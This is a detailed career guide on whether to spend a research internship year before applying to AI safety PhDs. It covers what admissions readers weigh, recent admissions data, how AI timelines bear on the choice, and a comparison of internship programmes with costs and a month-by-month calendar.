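# Taking a research internship year before applying to AI safety PhDs

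## The advice, and what PhD admissions committees look for

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the people who lead research in the field have a PhD. In the last year of their first degree, students who hope to join them choose whether to apply for PhDs now or to spend a year or so on supervised research first. They have to decide early. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, for example, closed applications on 1 December 2025 for entry in September 2026, according to its *Admission Process*. Students who want to go straight into a PhD therefore apply about half a year before they graduate, with only the research they have done by then.

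An internship year is a year or so spent mainly on research between a first degree and applying to or starting a PhD. It can include one or more research internships, which are fixed periods of supervised work on a research project outside a degree, usually lasting three to six months. Some people instead take a paid research assistant job in a research group for one or two years, which universities often call a predoctoral post. Others join MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors for a funded project. A student who already has a PhD offer may be able to defer, which means accepting the place and starting a year later with the university's agreement.

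The advice to consider a research internship year before a PhD comes mainly from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and 80,000 Hours. CHAI is a research centre at UC Berkeley, founded in 2016 and led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several of its PhD students have written or spoken about applying, Adam Gleave at the greatest length. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that offers career advice, both published and one-to-one, with a focus on risks from AI. Its one-to-one advice is free. Both treat the PhD as a large commitment, since it takes four to six years in the US and often three or four in the UK.

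### What Gleave and 80,000 Hours advise

Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, wrote as a doctoral student who had helped with PhD admissions. (The guide is dated July 2020 but mentions Anthropic, founded in 2021, so he must have edited parts of it later.) His central claim is that research experience decides who gets into a top programme, and that committees measure it by publications and letters of recommendation. These letters are confidential and ideally come from researchers who have supervised the applicant's research. Gleave thinks an applicant with no publications is extremely unlikely to get into a top-5 programme, but he gives no figures, so this is best read as an insider's impression. He thinks grades only have to be good enough, citing Stanford's minimum of 3.6 out of 4.0 as one of the stricter ones, and would spend any remaining time on research.

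In his guide, Gleave treats the year out as a fallback. If a first round of applications brings no offer from a top research group, he thinks it is probably worth spending one or two years gaining more research experience before starting a PhD. He has several reasons for valuing a top group so highly. Only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI topics, so a student elsewhere in effect commits to a topic before knowing the field well, and many people change topic. Much of what a PhD student learns comes from other students. It is hard to keep up with fast-moving areas from published papers alone. Prestige also still seems to matter when universities hire professors. The first reason is a large part of the argument, but it applies less to someone who already knows what they want to work on and has found a good adviser for it at a lower-ranked university.

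Gleave considers an internship in a machine learning group at least as good a way to gain this experience as a research master's degree, though harder to get. He adds that committees hold applicants with a master's to a higher standard, expecting significant research, including publications. He also warns that AI safety internships may be worse preparation for applications than other internships.

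80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review with estimates from 2022 and 2023, starts with whether to do a PhD at all. It distinguishes research leads, who set research directions and propose projects, from contributors, who carry them out. The vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but many contributors do not need one. The review recommends that people who cannot tell which role would suit them test it with a project or an internship. It also suggests working as a predoctoral research assistant, which can be useful whether or not they go on to a PhD, provided the research is relevant to their later career.

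The review is more specific than Gleave about the entry bar. An applicant to a top-20 machine learning PhD programme would probably need something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author conference paper. Workshop papers are presented at workshops attached to conferences, and are shorter and less selective than conference papers, which go through full review at one of the main machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The first author in this field has usually done most of the work, so the applicant would need one small project of their own and a substantial supporting role in a bigger one. 80,000 Hours thinks it "very possible" that reaching this point will take a year or two as a research assistant, and notes that those posts are competitive too.

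The 80,000 Hours article and Gleave's guide are not independent, since Gleave reviewed the article, which sends readers to his guide and lists largely the same internships. His view has stayed roughly the same since. In a later post, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan concede that research assistants mostly carry out other people's ideas, but consider the job fairly well suited to PhD applications, because professors can write strong letters and usually design such projects to be publishable.

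So the advice is for people who have applied and received no offer from a top group, people who do not yet have the papers and references, and people unsure whether research suits them. Neither source advises a student with a good publication and strong letters to wait. Gleave describes his guide as "only my personal opinion", and CHAI does not appear to have issued an official recommendation. Rachel Freedman, another CHAI PhD student, has offered her own test for when waiting a year makes sense.

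### How readers work through an application

Gleave says that graduate students in AI usually screen the applications first, then pass a shortlist to professors whom the applicant has named or who work on related topics. One of his Berkeley colleagues read 120 applications in one year, spending around 8 minutes on each, or 16 hours in total. Applications run to about 20 to 30 pages, so the colleague spent roughly 16 to 24 seconds per page. The colleague suspected that the average reviewer spent less, though reviewers spend longer on marginal cases.

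Departments differ in who does this reading. In *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a computer science professor who had read thousands of application folders by 2021 describes a system in which professors do it themselves. A committee watches overall standards and the number of offers, while individual professors or groups very often decide on the applicants in their own area. The reading is similarly quick, and the professor tells applicants to check whether someone who spent one minute on their statement of purpose would want to read on. Some applications never reach the right person. At UC San Diego, PEARLS Lab's *Info for prospective students* warned applicants that naming the lab's head, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, was the only way to make sure he would see their application. In the UK, much of the selection happens before applicants submit the form, since they normally contact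 a possible supervisor first, agree a topic and write a research proposal of two or three pages.

A publication does well under these conditions. It takes up one line of a CV, and a reader in the field knows within seconds what a paper at that venue means, because reviewers have already examined the work. A letter takes longer to read, but a supervisor can include details that appear nowhere else, such as which ideas were the applicant's and what they did when an experiment failed. The letter also shows how much the applicant contributed to a paper. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* points out that a listed author may have been the project's intellectual leader or may have written a few scripts, and an admitting professor wants to know which.

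The same professor calls admissions a process of trust, in which praise counts for more when it comes from a colleague whose standards the admissions reader knows. A supervised internship is therefore probably most valuable to students from universities the admissions reader has never heard of, because their grades are hard to interpret.

High grades separate applicants less well because so many applicants have them. MIT EECS's *Graduate Admissions Information Letter* says admission depends on grades, three letters of recommendation and a statement of objectives, among other things, but it sets no official grade cut-off. The department turns down hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials every year. Poor grades can still hurt an application, especially in courses close to the applicant's intended topic.

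*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how PhD admission relates to grades and research experience. It analysed about 171,000 applications, across all fields, to one large US public university between 2013 and 2023, of which 15% were successful. It compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, adjusting for grades, test scores, the rank of the undergraduate university and several other things. Applicants who had been through a mentored research scheme, typically as undergraduates, were about 8 percentage points more likely to get an offer. A full grade point on the four-point scale was associated with an increase of about 14 percentage points, but an applicant with a 3.7 can't gain a full grade point. Moving from 3.7 to 3.9 corresponds to just under 3 percentage points, about a third of the figure for research experience.

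This fits Gleave's advice to stop at good-enough grades, but the students who get onto research schemes may be stronger in ways the data do not show. The sample also includes both history and computer science, and the model does not include publications.

Xiang and colleagues also looked at applicants changing field, as many people entering AI safety from physics or mathematics will be. An average-sized change was associated with a drop of only 0.8 percentage points in the chance of admission. Having a recommender who publishes in the target field seemed to remove about three quarters of that drop, though this result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance between fields.

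### The entry bar in 2025 and 2026

Gleave's numbers describe admissions around 2020, when competition was already growing. Cho, in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS'24*, describes a flood of applicants for AI PhDs, while the number of places depended on how many professors could take students. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* suggests as a rule of thumb that AI professors choose students as if their university were one tier higher. In November 2024, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post urging junior AI safety researchers to apply, warned that they might struggle to get a good offer without clear evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers who had mentored them. In the comments, Stephen McAleese estimated an acceptance rate of about 10% at the UK's doctoral training centres in AI, which admit and fund students in cohorts.

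On their own pages, professors give applicants slightly softer advice than the top-5 rule. In *Advice to Prospective Students*, a UC San Diego professor reports rarely admitting anyone on grades alone, and expects machine learning applicants coming from a first degree to have relevant project experience, "if not published work". The professor wants applicants with a master's to have one or two papers in the venues where the lab publishes, which matches Gleave's warning about master's degrees. The head of Yale's Graph and Geometric Learning lab finds that most applicants have research experience and a paper under submission, though some have no top conference paper yet. Keen students are invited to join one of the lab's existing projects well before the deadline. PEARLS Lab tells readers of its sample statements that it is fine to have fewer papers than the applicants who wrote them. In *What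 not to do in CS PhD Application*, binomial14, who applied in the 2026 round, reports that people with no publications still get into top programmes every cycle.

These are scattered pages, and one is an anecdote, but they all suggest that research experience is close to a requirement and that many competing applicants have a paper. This is unusual among the sciences. In astronomy, 97% of the programmes that answered a survey for the *AAS Graduate Admissions Task Force* (2025) called letters important, but 83% said that most of the students they admit have no refereed paper.

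Luck also affects admissions, so one department's rejection is weak evidence about an applicant. Gleave got into Berkeley, Washington, Oxford and Cambridge but was waitlisted at MIT and rejected by Carnegie Mellon. MIT rejected Freedman, but she got into Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford.

Funded places in the US have become scarcer since 2025. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second large fall in a row. They blame uncertain federal funding and say universities have turned away highly qualified applicants in fields including AI. Both work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for that funding.

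Any one applicant's chances probably fell by less than 15%, because international applications dropped by 21% while domestic ones rose by only 3%. If about half of all applicants come from abroad, as at the university that Xiang and colleagues studied, total applications fell by about 9%, and an admission rate of 15% would have fallen to about 14%. Domestic applicants may have fared worse than this average, since more of them applied and universities cut their offers to domestic students too.

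These figures combine all fields, and the cuts are uneven. Lafalaise and Lee (2025) reported in *The Harvard Crimson* that Harvard had cut PhD places in its Science division by 75%, and that some students there were putting off their applications, but Harvard teaches computer science in a separate engineering school. The University of Arizona reports in *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* that it increased its doctoral admissions in 2026 and held international ones almost level, while comparable public universities cut theirs by 17% on average. Computing may be better protected than most subjects. In Deng's (2026) *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*, Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, said that it was difficult to plan ahead, but he thought some of the new federal AI programmes looked promising.

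The bigger change since 80,000 Hours set its bar may be that a paper now proves less about the person who submits it. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, found that a coding agent, given a few starting papers and a generic outline of the research process, could produce a plausible workshop submission after a few hours of computing. Submissions to NeurIPS roughly doubled in a year, to around 40,000. The organisers of ICLR likewise wrote, in their policies for the 2027 conference, that it has become much easier to generate something that looks like a research publication. A first-author workshop paper was half of the 80,000 Hours bar, and an admissions reader in late 2026 has good reason to discount one that comes with no explanation of who did the work. A supervisor who watched the project for six months can give that explanation, so their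 letter probably counts for more than it used to, relative to the paper.

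## Deciding between applying now and taking a year first

Students can apply for PhDs and research internships in the same winter, so they don't have to choose between the two until offers arrive in spring. But they do have to decide by December whether a PhD application this year is worth the work. That depends on whether the job they want needs a PhD, whether they know they like research, and whether they already have a paper and a strong recommendation letter about their research. If they have neither, it also depends on whether they would spend the extra year on research.

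### Four questions to ask first

Professors need a PhD and most research leads have one, but engineers and other contributors often don't. Lewis Hammond, then a PhD student, said on an AI Safety Support panel in November 2021 that DeepMind regularly recruited people with a master's degree and sometimes people with only a bachelor's. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a PhD in Germany, points out that the heads of interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. They may be poor models for a newcomer, though. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his success was mostly luck, including having joined a tiny field at the right time. Someone who wants to be an engineer can probably apply for jobs and internships instead of PhDs.

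Students who don't know whether they like research should find out before committing four to six years to a PhD. In the comments on the post he wrote with colleagues, Gleave suggests trying research at a university, through a thesis or a short research assistant job, and talking to PhD students in the departments they are considering. If they still expect to dislike a PhD after that, he thinks they are probably right. In *Undergrad to PhD, or not*, the computer scientist John Hewitt advises trying an ordinary job in the field as well.

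An internship tests only part of what a PhD involves. An intern usually has a set project and an end date a few months away, while a PhD student may work alone for much longer before learning whether an idea was any good. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists this among the reasons PhD students tend to be unhappy. Disliking an internship is therefore fairly strong evidence against doing a PhD, but enjoying one is weaker evidence in favour.

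A student who already meets the entry bar, with a paper or two and a supervisor who will vouch for them, should normally apply now. Students just below it are harder to advise, because applicants are poor judges of their own chances. Pablo Moreno, another panellist, came from a Spanish university he called unknown, and was surprised when both Oxford and Cambridge accepted him for a master's. He concluded that applicants have very little to lose by trying.

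For students planning the summer before their final year, Hewitt recommends going into industry to get some perspective if three professors have supervised their research and could write them letters. Otherwise, he suggests they consider doing more research. He adds that a strong relationship with one professor is generally better than brief work with many. Rachel Freedman, the CHAI student on the panel, advised applicants to have a recommender mention any paper still under review at the application deadline.

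Freedman thought that waiting a year was likely to be worthwhile for people who had applied and received no offers, if they had papers due out in that year or a relevant research post to go to. A year of anything else probably wouldn't strengthen the application, so it probably wasn't worth the wait. She described herself as an extremely rare exception. Her own fallback was a technical master's, because she already had publications but had never taken a linear algebra course.

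A student who graduates in May and applies in December has only about six months of full-time research to show the committee, and a paper begun in June may at best be under review by then. Students who already have a project under way therefore gain much more from the year than those who have to start a new one.

### The case for applying anyway

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that people should consider applying even if they are unsure they want a PhD. Someone who applied in December 2024 would start around September 2025, while someone who skipped that round couldn't start until September 2026. Their views and circumstances could change a lot before then, and applying keeps the option open. The post's author had applied a year earlier, after about a year of safety work, while quite unsure about doing a PhD. He got a few good offers and became keener over the following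 months, though he still thought he might not take one up.

He suggests that applicants can wait until September to decide, as long as they are open about this with their future supervisor. But most US universities want an answer by mid-April, so a student who waits has to accept the place first, then withdraw if they choose the internship year. By then the supervisor has made plans, and another applicant may have missed out.

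Applying takes a modest amount of time and money. The post estimates at least a few days of full-time work, and up to a few weeks for careful applications to many places. Fees are around $80 each, so ten applications cost about $800. One commenter notes that the first application takes most of the effort because the statement of purpose is easy to adapt for other universities. Another, who applied in chemistry, had more success than better-qualified friends by tailoring each application.

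If an acceptable offer would save the student a year, a 10% chance of getting one saves about five weeks on average, which is more time than most people spend on applying. This estimate only applies to students who would take the offer, and it assumes that the year out has no value of its own.

Applying now also takes up referees' time. Most applications need three letters, and busy referees can't write much about a student who has done little research. A commenter who had received several late requests that week suggested giving referees notes on specific pieces of work, or offering them a rough first draft of the letter. Students who have no research supervisor to ask would probably do better to skip the round and spend those weeks on research.

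### Rejections, weaker offers and deferral

A student who applies and gets no offers can then take the year, provided it passes Freedman's test. Gleave and Freedman both treat reapplying as normal. Departments set their own rules on repeat applications, so applicants should check for a limit before counting on a second attempt. They will have to pay the fees again and ask their referees for updated letters. Luck plays a part in admissions, so even an unchanged application might do better the second time, but that is a poor reason to wait a year.

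An offer from a less prestigious university is a harder case. In a 2020 guide, Gleave favoured one or two more years of research over starting outside a top group. Freedman disagreed in 2021. She had wanted to get into Berkeley or Stanford because she knew of people doing safety-relevant research there, but many more labs had become open to such work in the few years since. She thought students should look for good collaborators, a good adviser and a suitable topic, and hold out for a top-four programme only if all the labs they wanted to join were at those universities. Stephen Casper, also on the panel, added that long-distance collaboration is common in AI safety, and that he had written two papers with someone he had never met.

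Freedman's approach is better for students who already have a topic and a supervisor in mind, and Gleave's is better for those who are undecided. In 2024, Gleave still thought that it "matters enormously" where someone does their PhD, because students learn judgement from the researchers around them. He also thought that working as an engineer at a top AI safety nonprofit would probably be better than doing a PhD in a low-ranked programme with nobody working on safety. Nanda says the most famous supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time for their students. He recommends asking those students in private how much time they get.

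A student with a good offer who still wants the year can ask to defer. Policies vary between universities and departments, and the supervisor's funding may not be available a year later. The student also no longer needs the papers and letters that are the main reason to take the year. Deferring might still be worthwhile to test fit, or to take a post that won't come up again. But PhD students can do internships too, and Gleave and colleagues recommend them for staying in touch with safety work. Nanda says it is often quite easy to take a year's leave once enrolled. Declining a good offer to reapply looks like the worst choice, especially while US universities are cutting places.

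### The dates for a student graduating in May 2027

| Route | Applies | Starts | Finishes in the US (4 to 6 years) | Finishes in the UK (3 to 4 years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to a PhD | December 2026 | Autumn 2027 | 2031 to 2033 | 2030 to 2031 |
| Offer deferred by a year | December 2026 | Autumn 2028 | 2032 to 2034 | 2031 to 2032 |
| Internship year, then application | December 2027 | Autumn 2028 | 2032 to 2034 | 2031 to 2032 |

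The choice of country can matter more than the year out. A student who takes an internship year and then does a UK PhD will finish in 2031 or 2032, about when the fastest students who went straight into a US programme will finish. But Hammond, about halfway through his UK PhD, thought it was "way too short".

The year may also delay a student's career by less than twelve months. Gleave and colleagues explain that in many well-run labs, new PhD students first work closely under more senior students. Someone who arrives with research experience could skip that stage and start on their own ideas sooner.

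### Whether AI progress changes the answer

In its career review, 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s. It still argues that whether to do a PhD doesn't depend much on "timelines", the field's term for estimates of when this will happen. Its main reason is that jobs and people vary so much that finding a good match probably matters more than starting a few years earlier. It adds that PhD students can do useful research and can drop out fairly easily if time turns out to be short. Alex Lawsen, one of its advisers, makes the same case in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*.

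Gleave, who finished his PhD in 2022, gives timelines more weight, though he argued in a 2024 post that more people in AI safety should do PhDs. He thinks a PhD is usually the best training for research leads because of the feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether it is promising, so a student who proposes ideas every week learns much faster than one working alone. Research contributors get less practice at proposing ideas and getting feedback on them. He estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so the route looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time, and much better to someone who expects it in ten years.

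A commenter objected that "within ten years" could mean next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could plausibly make someone's research three times as good.

As a rough calculation from those numbers, suppose a person's research stops mattering *T* years from now, and a PhD takes five years and triples the value of each year's work afterwards. If the work done during the PhD has no value, the total is 3 × (*T* − 5), compared with *T* for someone who starts work immediately, so the PhD is worth more if *T* is more than 7.5 years. If PhD research is worth as much as any other beginner's, the PhD is worth more whenever *T* is more than five, and the two options are equal otherwise. A lot therefore depends on whether the student can do useful safety research during the PhD, which depends largely on the supervisor and topic.

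An internship year leaves *T* − 6 years after the PhD instead of *T* − 5. With ten years to go, that is four years instead of five, so the internship has to make the later work 25% better to break even. The work has to be only 11% better with fifteen years to go, but twice as good with seven. These figures understate the case for the internship year because they ignore any useful research done during it. Still, they suggest that 80,000 Hours is right about long timelines and much less so about short ones.

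In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that students don't have to finish a PhD. He described it as "an environment to learn and gain skills", which a student should leave if a clearly better research job comes along. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels to drop out a few years early and join his team, though he admitted he was biased about whether that was the right decision. He also said that the field needs people who can set new research agendas, and that PhDs are often better for learning this than industry jobs, where managers allow less freedom.

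If students can leave early, the finishing dates in the table matter less, and a student with a good offer has less reason to delay starting. Leaving can upset a supervisor, though, and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes students who ought to quit but find it too hard emotionally. Its author had committed in advance to reconsidering, which made leaving easier.

Evidence from late 2026 strengthens the case for taking AI timelines seriously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But they failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, which runs models after training, and OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

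Interns and new PhD students spend much of their time on tasks that take a few hours, such as running experiments and fixing code, although these are far smaller than a PhD project. If agents take over more of that work, a year spent mainly on implementation will be worth less, and practice in choosing and judging ideas will be worth more. This supports Gleave's argument for PhDs, but if agents keep improving, it is also risky to rely on a plan whose benefits come only after 2031. Universities may also struggle to match the spending of the heaviest users of coding agents, some of whom run up bills of $23,000 a day.

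Academics writing in 2026 have mostly defended the PhD. Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, tells his students at MIT that their job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, so if the frontier moves they can move with it. He expects people to take about as long as before to become experts, because the human brain limits how fast they learn. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, expects society to value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them. Both are giving opinions, and Isola's point about moving with the frontier assumes a supervisor who lets students change topic, whereas some students have to work on whatever project their supervisor's grant pays for.

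*Policy career planning*, which is about policy jobs, takes the opposite view that a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane" if the next one to four years are critical. Anyone who thinks the same is true of technical research has little reason to spend a year trying to get into a PhD that starts in autumn 2028. They would do better to apply for safety jobs now and choose internships that could lead to one.

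## Choosing an internship and planning the year

### CHAI's internship

CHAI interns work on a research project for 12 to 16 weeks, mentored by a PhD student or postdoc. For the 2026 round, CHAI paid $5,000 a month to interns at Berkeley and $3,500 to remote ones, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a listing on an online opportunities board. The listing's description, which an AI tool wrote, also claims that most projects lead to a first-author workshop paper. CHAI's own earlier call said only that a project "may culminate in a workshop or conference paper" (CHAI, 2020). For applicants who get an interview, it's worth asking the mentor what their last few interns published.

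Choosing a mentor matters as much as choosing a centre. The mentors CHAI has listed include Ben Plaut, who trains AI agents to notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, and Sidhika Balachandar, who works on fairness in healthcare. A student who wants to find out whether they like safety research would learn much more from a project with Plaut than from one with Balachandar.

CHAI's selection process took about three months in the round that closed in November 2023. Applicants sent a CV, a transcript and either a cover letter or a research proposal. Most interns arrive without a project in mind, so CHAI uses the cover letter to match them with a mentor who has one. Applicants who passed the first review took an online programming test, with results due by late December. Interested mentors interviewed applicants in January and made offers by mid-February, usually for a start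 in April or May.

CHAI's 2026 internship round closed on 5 October 2025. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending an hour on the form and two hours on the test, which offered a choice of three programming problems. CHAI didn't ask for references, which helps students who haven't yet worked with a researcher.

It is unclear whether CHAI will take interns in 2027. CHAI's *Work With Us* page listed no internship in November 2025, but the 2026 deadline had already passed by then. It is more worrying that there was no sign of a 2027 call by early December 2026, since earlier deadlines fell before that point in the year. Students can email CHAI to ask, but it is safer to plan the year assuming the answer will be no.

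### The alternatives

MATS is the best-known alternative. It will pay fellows $19,200 for a project from 1 June to 20 August 2027, and will cover housing, food and travel. Applications open on 17 December 2026. Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*.

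The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) runs a shorter programme near Harvard. Its *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* advertised nine weeks with a $10,000 stipend and mentors from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern.

Students can also join a university machine learning group that doesn't work on safety, either for a summer or as a research assistant, or take a research master's. Pay and entry standards vary too much between universities for a single figure to be useful.

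| Option | Length | Pay | Who can apply | Chance of a place | Usual output | Who could write the letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHAI internship (2026 terms) | 12 to 16 weeks | $5,000 a month, or $3,500 remote | People with a maths and computing background | Unpublished | Workshop paper, sometimes a conference paper | PhD student or postdoc |
| MATS, summer 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing and food | Anyone with research potential | About 5% in summer 2026 | Paper or report | Usually a researcher at a company or nonprofit |
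| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Stipend stated in the job listing | No PhD, papers or machine learning experience needed | At most 1.6% in autumn 2025 | Paper or other public work | Anthropic researcher |
| CBAI fellowship (2026 terms) | 9 weeks in summer | $10,000, plus housing for non-locals | People allowed to work in the US | Up to 15 places in spring | Paper or policy report | Possibly a professor |
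| General machine learning group | Often a summer, but flexible | Varies | Varies; some schemes take only current students | Varies | Part of a paper | Professor, given regular contact |
| Research assistant post | 1 to 2 years | Salary | Usually graduates | Competitive | Papers, often as a supporting author | Professor |
| Research master's | 1 to 2 years | Usually none, and often fees | Graduates | Better than for internships | Thesis, sometimes a paper | Professor |

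Some internships exclude people who have already graduated. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, advertised an autumn 2026 internship (*Research engineer intern*) that was open only to people enrolled at a university. Gleave notes that Carnegie Mellon's summer robotics scheme takes only undergraduates. Students can apply for these internships before their final year, but not for the year after they graduate.

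The bigger problem is that the paid safety programmes may be harder to get into than a PhD. The acceptance rates for MATS and Anthropic in the table come from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, which puts the paid, full-time programmes as a group at 3% to 10%. Based on anecdotal evidence, it suggests that the typical successful applicant already has a first-author paper at a main machine learning conference, or something equivalent. That is more than 80,000 Hours thinks a top-20 PhD programme requires. Neither MATS nor Anthropic requires papers, and some of their applicants are experienced researchers or engineers, so new graduates needn't rule themselves out. But someone who applied to five programmes with a 5% chance at each would have only about a 23% chance of getting any offer, even if the decisions were independent.

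It therefore makes sense to apply to several programmes and have a fallback at a university. yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven applications and received three offers. The MATS application took 22 of those hours, but many of the answers could be reused in other applications. The *Roadmap* suggests starting with a part-time online programme such as SPAR, which pairs volunteers with mentors and accepts about 20% of applicants who apply to several of its projects. SPAR is unpaid, but a student can do it in the final year of a degree and have a result to show before applying to full-time programmes.

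Students should be more careful with programmes that charge. In the comments on the *Roadmap*, one reader criticised Algoverse's main research programme, saying it cost about $3,000 and gave participants a roughly 70% chance of a NeurIPS workshop paper. Its founder replied that the fee pays for mentoring and computing, and that reviewers hold its papers to the same standard as any others. Even if the founder is right, an admissions reader who knows those odds will probably give the paper less weight. Algoverse's separate AI safety fellowship is free.

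### A safety programme or a general group

In his 2020 guide, Gleave wrote that safety internships might be worse preparation for PhD applications, because mentoring was often more limited in a new and fast-growing field and papers on some safety topics were harder to publish. But he thought that interns would come to understand safety research better, and that those who impressed a lab would find it easier to join later.

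Both of his reasons look weaker in 2026. MATS has more than 100 mentors and gives each fellow a research manager. CBAI also employs research managers, and members of its first cohort had work accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR, according to *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. An intern in a busy university lab could easily get less attention. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, but Anthropic doesn't separate peer-reviewed papers from other publications, and admissions committees care about the difference.

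Gleave's warning probably still applies to the part-time programmes. At AI Safety Camp, volunteer teams work on a mentor's proposal. Gleave found the mentoring there fairly hands-off and thought the mentors were often not in a good position to write recommendation letters. He recommended the camp mainly to people already doing a PhD.

The main disadvantage of the full-time programmes now is probably the recommendation letter, because its reader may not know the writer. A professor who works on AI safety will probably recognise the name of a senior researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but one who works on computer vision may not, and neither is likely to know a first-year PhD student at CHAI. Students who plan to apply mostly to professors interested in safety lose little by choosing a safety programme. Those who plan to apply widely would do better in a general group where a professor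 knows their work, even if the topic is less appealing. CBAI's academic mentors might offer both a safety topic and a professor's letter, but students have only nine weeks to impress them.

Authorship also matters. A CHAI intern who runs their own project has a good chance of being first author, whereas many fellowships put several people on one project. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, accepts people first, then forms teams and matches them with projects. yeedrag disliked this because applicants can't tell whether any of the projects will interest them. Applicants may want to ask how a team will decide the order of authors before they accept a place on it.

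Gleave recommends that students who want to join a general group get an introduction from a professor who has taught or worked with them. If they can't get one, he suggests they read the group's research closely and write a message specific to it, perhaps to a PhD student or postdoc first, because professors receive so many generic emails. Groups advertise most internships for the summer but are often flexible about dates.

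### Money, visas and health insurance

A student who graduates in May 2027 and starts a PhD in September 2028 has to support themselves for about 15 months. A CHAI internship at Berkeley would take up three or four of those months and pay about $15,000 to $20,000 in total before tax. If the student lives on $2,500 a month, which would be tight in Berkeley, the 15 months cost $37,500, so they still have to find $17,500 to $22,500. A remote internship pays $10,500 to $14,000, but the student could live somewhere cheaper or with family.

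MATS is much better in this respect. If it offers its summer 2027 fellows the same extension as the winter cohort, those who get the full 12 months will be funded until August 2028, just before the PhD starts. A research assistant's salary can also cover the whole period. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists other paid programmes, including LASR Labs, which pays £15,000 for June to September 2027, and the five-month Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, which pays $8,400 a month, or $42,000 in total. Students who can't count on any of these should arrange paid work for the autumn before accepting a short internship, ideally part-time so that they can finish the paper.

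Visa support varies. MATS covers the cost of a J-1, the US visa for exchange visitors. CBAI required spring 2026 fellows to have a work permit already, such as OPT or CPT, which allow international students at US universities to work in their field. CPT is for students who are still enrolled, so a recent graduate would normally need OPT. OPT holders can usually spend no more than 90 days in total without a job, so long gaps between placements are risky. CHAI has accepted international interns and allowed remote work, but interns working from abroad should check how their own country taxes the stipend.

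An internship stipend may not include health insurance, which is easy to forget. Americans can usually stay on a parent's plan until they turn 26. Everyone else going to the US should ask about cover before accepting a place, and budget for cover in the months between programmes.

### A calendar for someone graduating in May 2027

The conference dates below follow the pattern of recent years, so students should check them once the organisers publish the 2027 deadlines.

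| Month | Applications | Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September to November 2026 | CHAI's deadline, if there is a round (5 October in 2025) | Join a professor's project at the student's own university |
| December 2026 | MATS summer applications open on the 17th; most US PhD deadlines, for anyone also applying now | Get a first result |
| January 2027 | Write to machine learning groups | ICML deadline, usually late in the month |
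| February | CHAI offers, if there is a round | Continue the project |
| March | Apply for research assistant posts | Start writing it up |
| April | CBAI summer deadline (the 12th in 2026); answer any PhD offers | Finish the experiments |
| May | Settle money, visa and housing | NeurIPS deadline, usually in the first half of the month |
| June | MATS autumn deadline (the 7th in 2026) | Start the internship and get the simplest version working |
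| July | List PhD programmes and possible supervisors | Main experiments; decide whether to narrow the project |
| August | Ask three people for letters | NeurIPS workshop deadlines, usually late in the month |
| September | Contact UK supervisors | ICLR deadline, usually late in the month; NeurIPS decisions |
| October | Draft the statement of purpose; send notes to referees | Follow-up experiments |
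| November | Finish the forms; tell referees any news | ICLR reviews usually come out |
| December 2027 | Submit, in some cases by the 1st | |

A student who starts research in June has missed the May deadline for NeurIPS. The next big conference, ICLR, has a deadline in September, at about the time a 16-week internship ends, but it doesn't usually announce decisions until January. A project begun in June could become an accepted workshop paper by December, but only if it is ready to submit after about twelve weeks.

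To get a conference paper accepted, the student needs to submit to ICML in January or NeurIPS in May, so the research has to start during the final year of the degree. This is the main reason to join a project at one's own university in the autumn, even a small one. If ICML rejects the paper in spring, the student often has just enough time to revise it for NeurIPS.

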